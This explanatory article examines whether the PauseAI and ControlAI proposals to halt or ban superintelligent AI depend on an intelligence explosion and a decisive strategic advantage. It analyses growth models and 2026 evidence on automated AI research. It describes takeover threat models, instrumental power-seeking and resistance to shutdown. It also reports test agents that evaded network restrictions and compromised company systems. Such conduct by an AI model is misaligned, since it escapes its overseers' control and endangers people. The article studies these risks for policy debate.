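# Do the PauseAI and ControlAI proposals depend on a fast AI takeover?

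## The two campaigns and what they ask for

PauseAI and ControlAI are non-profit groups, both active by the end of 2023, that want governments to stop companies from building AI systems far more capable than people. Both warn that such systems could drive humanity extinct. Both ultimately want an international agreement, because a ban in one country would leave companies free to do the same work in another. PauseAI organises volunteers and street protests, and it asks for a halt to training the most powerful models until someone knows how to make them safe. ControlAI focuses mainly on lawmakers and the press, and it asks for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work.

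### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer who ran a software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He had been reading about AI safety for several years, according to Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, and PauseAI's *About Us* adds that he put his job on hold. The group's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *Legal Information* gives 13 February 2024 as the founding date of Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind what is now called PauseAI Global. Meindertsma chairs the board, and Maxime Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, is chief executive.

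PauseAI Global coordinates a federation of national chapters, including PauseAI UK, PauseAI France and PauseAI Germany. The chapters run their own campaigns and are starting to raise their own money, but Global controls the name and can withdraw a chapter's licence to use it. PauseAI UK, directed by Joseph Miller, was a division of Global until the federation formed. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026) puts the chapter's total cost at about £100,000 a year. In the comments on that post, the organisers count about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, plus perhaps 100 who reliably turn up when asked.

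PauseAI US is outside this arrangement. Holly Elmore founded and directs it, and it works with the other chapters only informally, although PauseAI's website lists her among the leaders of its national chapters. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer post for possible donors, Elmore describes letter-writing workshops around SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and joint work with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose main worry is the copying of performers' likenesses. Most people who speak of PauseAI's demands mean Global's written proposal, which PauseAI UK treats as its own main policy goal.

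Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes (2026) make the case for protest in *Existential AI Safety Needs an Effective Social Movement* with an imagined scene. An expert from ControlAI gives a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing. She more or less believes it but does nothing, because no voter has ever written to her about the subject. PauseAI wants to mobilise such voters. Da Rui and Fournes say a real member, Saskia Bricmont, told them much the same at a conference in Brussels in February 2026. She agreed with them but needed more public support. They put PauseAI's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, with an organised presence in more than 15 countries. They were raising money when they wrote this, so they probably presented the record favourably.

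The growth in London is easier to check, because reporters were there. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Miller says that PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023, was just him and one other man. About 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in February 2026, and *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) reported hundreds on the way to Downing Street that November. These are still tiny numbers for a national demonstration in London.

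Stop AI, a separate group from PauseAI despite the similar name, is known for direct action against OpenAI. The two groups appeared together in the news in April 2026, after a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's chat server. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

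PauseAI's central demand is short. PauseAI (2024) asks governments to halt the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023, until developers know how to build such systems safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. It wants a treaty to carry the halt, on the ground that no country or company will give up its competitive position for long while others carry on. The main measures are:

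- an international AI safety agency, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- approval by that agency of large training runs;
- separate approval of each deployment;
- verification, for instance by tracking chips and inspecting data centres;
- a ban on training with copyrighted material;
- liability of developers for crimes that people commit with their systems;
- in the longer term, limits on the publication of training algorithms and on faster hardware.

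### ControlAI

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI has a non-profit company in the United Kingdom and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of non-profit that can legally lobby. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register lists donations as its main source of money. Besides its early work on superintelligence, it campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024, according to a copy of its campaign list on Longterm Wiki. Its present campaign grew out of *A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

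ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which the group has followed since March 2025, has two steps. The group writes policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then informs everyone who matters in the democratic process and asks each of them to take a public position. ControlAI first tried this on British lawmakers, and more than one in three of those it briefed came out in support. Miotti reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, and credits this work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. By August 2026 the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, gave a total of more than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries, with more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers in support.

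All these counts come from ControlAI. The group publishes its British supporters' names, so anyone can check them, but its influence on a given debate is much harder to establish. ControlAI describes the lawmakers who joined the British pilot as recognising a risk of extinction from AI and favouring binding rules for the most powerful systems. A politician can hold both views without wanting a ban on superintelligence, so the list is weaker evidence of support for ControlAI's central demand than its length suggests.

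That central demand is that governments prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligent AI, because no method exists to contain or control it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments in September 2026 to act at once and not to wait for another warning shot. The national policies that ControlAI lists alongside are:

- a ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence;
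- a prohibition of dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking;
- a duty on companies to show, before they run an AI system, that it will not use a forbidden capability;
- a licensing system for advanced AI development.

ControlAI does not always define superintelligence the same way. Its home page defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", while its Direct Institutional Plan defines it as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. An AI could in principle be more intelligent than all of humanity and still lack factories, an army or money, so a law based on one definition would not necessarily cover the same systems as a law based on the other.

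### What the demands would cover

Neither group wants to ban AI in general. PauseAI's *FAQ* limits the demand to the largest general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, and says that most existing and future AI would stay legal. The demand does not cover software that looks for tumours in scans, for example.

To decide which models are large enough, PauseAI and several legislators use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. One of PauseAI's thresholds is 10^25 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would take 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would take eleven and a half days, or somewhat longer in practice because chips don't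 always run at full speed. Only an organisation with a large data centre can do that, which is why campaigners think governments could detect it.

The campaigners fear failures of alignment and loss of control. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. If they fail and the system is capable enough, loss of control may follow, meaning that people can no longer correct the system or switch it off, even when they want to. Developers might misalign a weak system without losing control of it or causing much harm, and a person might deliberately order an obedient system to do something terrible.

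A pause ends when a stated condition is met, while a prohibition has no end date or a distant one. In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, includes both. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would stop all development of systems above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place, and would separately ban superintelligence. The bill differs most from the companies' position on the superintelligence ban. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that OpenAI has described limits on capability that rise as safety techniques improve, whereas Sanders wants a permanent ban.

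The condition that ends a halt can matter more than whether it is called a pause or a ban. Under the House bill, the halt ends when officials finish a task, which a determined government could do in a year or two. PauseAI's halt ends when scientists have solved alignment and the public has democratic control. PauseAI concedes that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it would make the halt permanent. The ban in *A Narrow Path*, by contrast, has a term of 20 years.

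A halt on training would stop a company from building a model, while a restriction on release would only stop it from putting the model on the market before it passes some test. PauseAI wants both, and an incident in July 2026 shows why a rule on release might leave a gap. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that AI agents in internal testing at OpenAI got around their network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did not have to be in public use for this to happen. A halt on new training would not have covered them either if OpenAI had trained the underlying models before the halt began.

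### The question

The best-known argument for demands like these involves a sudden takeover. In this scenario, AI systems begin doing the research that produces better AI systems, progress accelerates beyond what institutions can follow (an intelligence explosion), and one system or its owner gains enough power to overrule everyone else (a decisive strategic advantage). If there is no intelligence explosion and nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage, which of the two groups' demands can still be defended?

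The supposition excludes a sudden jump in AI ability and a single winner. AI may still improve as fast as money, chips and researchers permit, and may overtake people in one field after another. Terrorists may still use it to design a weapon. Companies may still hand over so many decisions to systems they do not understand that nobody can easily take them back, and a government may use the same systems against its own citizens. In 2026 informed people disagree about whether the supposition is true, but it helps show what each demand depends on. A demand may survive unchanged, survive for a different reason, need rewriting, or lose its purpose.

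Much of the support for restrictions already comes from people who doubt the takeover story or whose reasons don't depend on it. PauseAI and a newer group, Pull the Plug, were among the organisers of the London march of February 2026. Pull the Plug's invitation to a later march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, complains of misinformation, surveillance, data centres and the theft of copyrighted work, and never mentions superintelligence. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reported that some of the February marchers worried about water use, jobs and the livelihoods of illustrators. One marcher with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that present models have anything like catastrophic capabilities but still named extinction as his main concern, so doubt about today's systems does not imply rejection of the takeover story. A founding director of PauseAI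 Australia, in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, guessed that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances. This is one organiser's impression of one chapter, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he was describing a risk to the movement.

Other marchers' beliefs contradict the supposition. Yeni Şafak quotes a 33-year-old man who thought AI might go from roughly human level to strong superintelligence within a year or two, and a 60-year-old man who spoke of an intelligence explosion and said nobody would win the race.

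The restrictions could be justified even without a fast AI takeover, because there can be other reasons for them. Many critics nevertheless argue that if an intelligence explosion is science fiction, there is no reason to pause. The campaigns invite this view, ControlAI more than PauseAI. ControlAI's home page goes directly from superintelligence before 2030 to human extinction, while PauseAI allows that superintelligence might take months or decades and asks people to act as if there were little time.

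Supporters can make the opposite mistake of treating any good reason to worry about AI as a reason to back the whole programme. An illustrator who objects to companies scraping her drawings has good reason to support PauseAI's proposed ban on training with copyrighted material, but it is much less clear why she should care whether a training run passes 10^25 operations.

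## The premises behind a sudden takeover, and how a demand can rest on them

The takeover story combines three separate claims. The automation claim is that AI systems can do AI research as well as today's researchers. The explosion claim is that each improvement then speeds up the next enough to set off an intelligence explosion. The advantage claim is that whoever is ahead at that point gains a decisive strategic advantage.

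People often treat the three as one, and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" makes that easy. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham collected the ways people use the phrase. Elon Musk uses it for any feedback from AI into AI development. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for development that runs without humans. Recursive self-improvement could therefore have begun by Musk's definition but not by Favaro and Clark's.

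### How the claims come apart

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why this does not follow. Better researchers make faster progress, but progress also uses up the easy ideas. If the remaining ideas get harder faster than the researchers get better, progress slows down even though machines do all the work. AI can also speed up research without the gains compounding. In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), raising the general productivity of research makes progress faster but does not affect whether progress amplifies itself.

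An explosion could also happen without producing a winner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several organisations that learn from one another. In that version, the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A company in that position could not easily pull ahead in secret, because it would lose the feedback from the others that had made it fast.

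The advantage claim comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument is mainly about timing. If the transition to superintelligence takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before its nearest rival has properly started, and nobody will be strong enough to stop it. If it takes years, several projects will be under way at once and may check one another. The standard for a decisive advantage is very high. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that even the United States fell short of it after the Cold War, because other countries and companies could still check its power.

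A government might also build up such an advantage over decades, without an explosion. Supposing that there will be no sudden takeover therefore means rejecting the explosion claim and the advantage claim separately. It doesn't mean rejecting the automation claim, because AI systems could do all of the world's AI research without a sudden takeover.

### The growth model

Economists analyse the explosion claim with a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

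dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, meaning how much ability developers can get from a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up improvement. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

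Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ / A^β. As the software gets better, growth slows unless research effort rises to make up for it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in other industries, from farming to semiconductors, has usually required more and more research.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate then rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

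Take λ = 1. If r is 1.3, β is about 0.77 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.23. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.23, or about 1.17, so the next doubling takes about 0.85 times as long. If r is 0.7, β is about 1.43, the growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make a gain of about a thousandfold, and the time they take also depends on how long the first one takes:

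| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months | Ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | about 27 years | about 4.5 years |
| 1 | equally long | 5 years | 10 months |
| 1.3 | 0.85 times as long | about 2.7 years | about 5.4 months |

The efficiency of AI software took roughly six months to double with human researchers, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. The one-month column is a guess at how long doubling might take if companies could suddenly run far more AI researchers than there are human ones, as Eth and Davidson expect.

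The starting speed matters about as much as r. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the first three doublings take a little over four months, compared with eighteen months at the old pace. A parliament might find that burst as hard to keep up with as an explosion, even though it later slows. If r is 1.3 and the first doubling takes six months, the parliament would have nearly three years. So knowing whether r is above or below 1 is not enough to tell whether a takeoff will be fast.

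Taken literally, the model with r at 1.3 also produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 6.8 times as long as the first doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that it is harder to reach than such models imply, because each improved system has to be trained before it can start improving the next. Growth can't become infinite unless that delay shrinks rapidly towards zero. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, so change could still be very rapid without the extreme case.

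### Estimates of r

If software has been improving steadily, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be growing about threefold a year, which puts r at 1, on the boundary. Eth and Davidson made the same kind of comparison and concluded that r is probably above 1, meaning that software is improving faster than research effort is growing. They measured effort by the number of human researchers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power that companies use for experiments. This computing power has grown at least as fast as staff numbers, so including it tends to lower the estimate of r.

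Neither result is firm. The estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list run from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Dividing the logarithms of these estimates by the logarithm of threefold growth in effort gives an r between about 0.4 and 2.1. Nobody has measured r well enough to say confidently that automated research must explode or that it must fizzle out.

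### The evidence in 2026

The automation claim has gained the most support. Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. People were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and running the data centres, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

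It is much less clear whether this work speeds up progress enough to sustain itself. The ratio r alone determines this only once AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much research effort a company gains from a more capable model and by how much more capable a model becomes when its software improves. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

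They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. If r is 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, are one point apart.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any such benefit, and Opus 4.8. That is a productivity gain of about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. On this evidence, the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

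This is only moderately reassuring. The 9% is an average, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. The threshold also depends on r. If r is 2.1, the top of the range, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the engineers' own estimate would exceed. If r is 0.4, it rises to about 40%. Whitfill and Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, wrote in their METR note that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

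An acceleration can also start and then stop, in several ways. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples, starting from the common complaint that such agents only take the low-hanging fruit. If AI can improve only the steps that make up half the cost of training a model, then even cutting the cost of those steps to nothing only halves the total. After that, further progress requires someone to improve the other steps.

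Computing power may be another limit, because researchers have to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether AI companies can replace computing power with more research labour. In one version of their analysis, they found that companies can. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of the leading models, they found that companies need more of both together. If so, a million extra AI researchers would soon run short of chips. Even with enough chips, someone has to divide the work between the researchers and combine the results, a difficulty that Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes.

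Hardware would not stay fixed in practice. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. This could speed up AI progress considerably, but adding chips takes longer than improving software, and local politics can obstruct it. Cunningham and colleagues note that residents' opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

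The most prominent case for worry is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026 by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. Its many authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but companies can copy AI systems and run them side by side, which could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. They think this could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less.

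Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider an explosion far from certain and list limited computing, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs as things that could prevent it. Most of these obstacles also appear in Cunningham and colleagues' list. The two groups disagree more about how governments should respond to the uncertainty than about how large it is. Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders about what their companies' systems can do, but their companies also benefit when people believe those systems are extremely powerful.

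Forecasting that AI research will be automated is also different from forecasting that AI progress will accelerate. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. In a METR survey of August 2025, the median expert gave only a 20% chance that effective computing, a measure that combines chips and software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8%. The survey is more than a year old and may be out of date, but even if respondents would give the same answers today, those answers would be consistent with Clark's forecast.

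### From a lead to a decisive advantage

In the growth model, an explosion could widen a lead. If two companies are on the same path, one six months behind the other, and software initially takes six months to double in quality, the leader's software starts out twice as good. If r is 1.3, it is about twenty times as good 29 months later, although the second company is still only six months behind. If r is 0.7, the leader's software is only a third better by then. The GovAI paper refers to this kind of widening when it warns that an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones.

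A company whose software is twenty times better than a rival's still does not dominate the world, because it has to run that software in buildings a government can enter, on electricity somebody else can cut off. The leap may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely, at first, to accelerate at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than at everything people find useful. They also warn that narrow gains could spill over into broader ones.

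Those who believe in a decisive advantage reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round such obstacles. In a 2023 article, Barten and PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, compared this to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. Anyone who plays him can predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict his moves.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, thought this was a bad analogy because the more intelligent side can lose if the other side starts from a better position. The reader said they could easily beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program, if it played without its queen, and that an angry bear would beat them in a cage match. They added that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm. They also argued that we know Carlsen will win a fair game because he has won so many before, but there is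 no such record of wars between humans and AI.

People replying quoted the objector's concession, in an earlier post, that the real world, unlike chess, has secret information, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent party. An AI would also have read nearly everything and would think far faster than people, so it might be the one to launch the missile. One person asked what, short of a global catastrophe, could count as proof that an AI would win.

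The queen example defeats the chess analogy as an argument because it shows that intelligence alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that people would win. Nobody knows how large an advantage in intelligence it takes to make up for having no army, and the lack of past wars of this kind favors neither side. The advantage claim is therefore a conjecture, with much less evidence behind it than the automation claim.

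There is another difference from chess that neither side raised. A player who starts without a queen usually lacks one for the rest of the game, but an AI system's position can improve every year as companies and governments give it access to their money, computers and machinery. In a fast takeoff, it would have to win from whatever position it held at the start, whereas in a slow one people might give it the resources it lacked, though they would have years to watch how it behaved.

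### One attempt or several

The chess article also contains an argument that matters more for policy. Barten and Meindertsma wrote that people usually solve hard problems by trial and error, but can't do so with an intelligence explosion, because the first trial of an uncontrolled superintelligence could be a disaster. If there is only one attempt, developers must know it will work before they make it. This is why someone might demand a complete halt until scientists have solved alignment, while for most technologies we are content to regulate, watch for accidents and improve the rules.

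The argument holds only if the first serious failure is beyond repair and the smaller failures before it do not teach people enough to prevent it. A decisive strategic advantage would make the failure irreparable, since nobody could switch the system off. An intelligence explosion would prevent most of the learning, since only weeks or months would separate systems too weak to do much harm from systems too strong to stop.

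Without those premises, people get warnings because weaker systems misbehave first, they can correct mistakes because no system is strong enough to stop them from doing so, and they can try again if an attempt to build a safe system fails. Some such warnings have already come. Olson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their most advanced models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most of the incidents caused no known harm outside the companies.

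A warning is only useful if somebody acts on it, and a company in a race may not. Some failures also allow no second attempt even without a takeover. For example, terrorists could use AI to design and release a deadly virus without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The argument that we get only one attempt still has some force for harms like these, but it then supports precautions against them, not necessarily a general halt.

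Superintelligence is still possible if the premises are false. In the table above, software with r at 0.7 improves a thousandfold in about 27 years if the first doubling takes six months, and sooner if companies buy more chips. Institutions would have time to prepare, but the resulting systems could be just as hard to align.

People could also lose control without any single moment of takeover. Bales examines this possibility by assuming that no single actor dominates, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues one goal without limit, while AI still comes to match or exceed people at more and more tasks. He argues that disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated wealth could worsen one another until they amount to an existential catastrophe, such as a permanent dictatorship. He doesn't claim that this is likely. He compares his method to how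 NASA engineers study possible mission failures, looking for those plausible enough to be worth preventing.

His third assumption makes his world safer than one in which only the explosion claim and the advantage claim are false. Without that assumption, AI systems could still have limitless ambitions, but they couldn't defeat everybody at once. Gradual loss of control is hard to correct by learning from mistakes, because each small transfer of decisions to a machine may look like a success at the time.

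### How to test a demand

A premise can appear in a demand's reason, its scope (the systems or activities it covers), its exit condition (what would end it) or its reach (who has to comply). The test used here is to look in each place for the assumption of an intelligence explosion or a decisive strategic advantage, remove it, and see what is left of the demand. The test was devised for this reference, and neither campaign has adopted it.

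If neither premise appears in a demand or in the reason for it, the demand stands unchanged. If a premise appears only in the reason, and some other danger justifies the same rule, the demand stands because of that other danger. If other dangers justify only a different rule, the demand has to be redesigned. For example, campaigners might want a ban to bind every country because one secret laboratory could conquer the world. Without that fear, an agreement among the few countries that can train the largest models might be enough. If a demand's only purpose was to prevent an explosion or a single winner, it lapses.

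The replacement reason has to be relevant and also strong enough to justify the demand. People may accept enormous sacrifices to prevent extinction, but much smaller ones to protect illustrators' incomes.

The verdicts also leave open whether the premises are true. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so a reasonable person might give an intelligence explosion a one-in-five chance. That person should not reject a demand just because the case for it fails without an explosion, just as a homeowner should not cancel fire insurance because the house probably won't burn down. They should weigh the protection the demand offers against its drawbacks.

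### The test applied to the 2023 open letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first prominent call for a pause, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

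Their reasons are surprisingly ordinary for a letter associated with fears of extinction. The signatories worry about propaganda, job losses, and a race to build systems that even their makers cannot understand or reliably control. They object to leaving such decisions to unelected technology executives. They do ask whether we should develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. But they never mention AI that improves itself or a single winner, and "eventually" suggests a longer process than a takeover in weeks. The footnotes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside works on job losses and the harms of language models. Some people presumably signed because they feared a sudden takeover, but the test applies to what the letter asks for and the reasons it gives.

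The scope of the pause fits the worry about unpredictability better than it fits the other reasons. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market, so people could have gone on using GPT-4 to write propaganda throughout the pause. The threshold makes sense because nobody knew what a larger model would be able to do, and this worry does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

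The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. This plan makes more sense if a takeover would be slow than if it would be fast. Six months is a reasonable time to write a first set of rules and improve them later if people can expect warnings and further attempts, but it is very little time to rule out every failure if a superintelligence's first failure would be fatal.

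The requirement that the protocols make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" looks more like the single-attempt argument, because it is far stricter than the standard we apply to cars or medicines. But the footnote to that phrase cites an OECD principle that AI should not pose unreasonable safety risks, which is how regulators treat most products. Someone who rejects the takeover premises could adopt the footnote's standard and keep the rest of the paragraph.

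The signatories wanted the pause to include "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter's complaint about a race explains this, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, whether or not the winner could rule the world. A fear that any laboratory anywhere might end civilisation would have required a stricter rule that also covered minor actors.

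The letter's demand therefore stands unchanged, except that that one safety standard might be softened. With slightly different wording, the demand would not have stood. If the signatories had asked for a halt until somebody could show that the next model would not set off an intelligence explosion, anyone who rejected the explosion claim would have considered the condition met on the first day. The letter did not produce a pause, and when the six months were up, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

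## Why PauseAI says development must pause

PauseAI began about two months after the open letter and adopted the same GPT-4 threshold, but its founder, Meindertsma, gave a reason for a pause that wasn't in the letter. In a 2023 TIME article, he and Otto Barten, who directs the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, explicitly cited recursive self-improvement as a reason to pause. The article gives the views of one PauseAI leader and an ally, and isn't an official PauseAI document.

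### The 2023 article and the 2024 page on urgency

Barten and Meindertsma's argument runs as follows:

1. AI may soon reach human level, meaning that it can do a broad range of mental tasks at least as well as people can.
2. AI research is one of those tasks, so a human-level AI could improve AI.
3. Each improvement helps to produce the next, and scientists have established no limit to this, so an intelligence explosion could follow.
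4. The explosion could end in a superintelligence that outsmarts people as people often outsmart insects.
5. A superintelligence could probably carry out any goal it had, and people could not stop it.
6. If its goal conflicted with human interests, it might drive us extinct as a side effect, as people do to other species when they farm more land.
7. Nobody knows how to make sure that it has the right goal.

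The step from AI that does AI research to an intelligence explosion is the weakest part of the argument, because progress can slow down without ever reaching a limit, as it does in the growth model when r is below 1.

Most of the later steps in the argument don't depend on an intelligence explosion. A superintelligence that companies built slowly, over 20 years, could also have the wrong goal. Barten and Meindertsma suggest that a malicious person might give it one, that its makers might not think the goal through, or that the goal might change during training. They say researchers had already observed inner misalignment, in which a model learns from limited data and then pursues the wrong goal in the real world. They also doubt that a right goal exists. Sam Altman may want something completely different from a superintelligence than a textile worker in Bangladesh does, and even goals everyone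 shared could have consequences nobody foresaw. Their example is the steam engine, whose inventors did not foresee climate change.

Barten and Meindertsma explain why people would lose by imagining a system that hacks large parts of the internet, fills social media with a convincing false reality, or pays people to do what it needs. This part of the argument does depend on the advantage claim.

PauseAI also worries that competition weakens safety testing. OpenAI spent seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 and published a detailed safety report, whereas Google released a rival model, PaLM 2, months later without mentioning similar tests. The signatories of the open letter had the same worry, which doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a single winner.

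Without an intelligence explosion, the article's claim that people get only one attempt would lose its support. So would part of its condition for resuming development, which was that regulators be convinced that a model risked neither an uncontrolled explosion nor a takeover. The reader who objected to the chess analogy thought the article was a reasonable summary of the case for a pause but leaned a bit too heavily on the idea of a godlike AI.

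PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, from about 2024, is the closest of its own pages to the article. It uses "Ilya threshold" for the point at which an AI is better at AI research than someone like Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Beyond that point, an AI might improve itself because somebody told it to, or because being smarter would help it with some other goal. Each round of improvement might take weeks, since OpenAI needed 34 days to train GPT-3. But the writer also thinks that a better way of running an existing model might bring a large gain within minutes, without new training. That would avoid the training delay that Ord emphasises, though the writer gives no reason to expect such gains to continue.

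PauseAI makes another argument on the same page that doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Companies were buying more chips, the chips were getting faster, and data and algorithms were improving too, so the gains multiplied. PauseAI says OpenAI trained ChatGPT on 10,000 chips, while Meta planned to have 600,000 chips, each ten times as fast, giving it 600 times the computing power. PauseAI thought such scaling might produce dangerous capabilities in a year or two.

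That time has passed. AI agents have since broken into another company's systems, but nobody has built a superintelligence. This doesn't refute PauseAI, which claimed only a small chance that was worth acting on. Both arguments on the page are about how soon superintelligence might arrive, and the page says little about why it would be dangerous. A reader who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion has one less reason to hurry.

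### PauseAI's argument about extinction

PauseAI's undated page *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* defines intelligence as how good something is at achieving its goals. It argues that people dominate other animals because we are more intelligent, and that we destroy their habitats without hating them. It says developers know how to make machines intelligent but not how to make them want what we want, and can't tell what goals a system will pursue after training.

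PauseAI argues that most goals could lead an AI to cause harm, because very different goals require the same means. An AI whose goal is to calculate pi and one whose goal is to cure cancer would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off or changed their goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. An AI might therefore seek power even if nobody gave it an ambition to rule, because power is useful for almost any goal.

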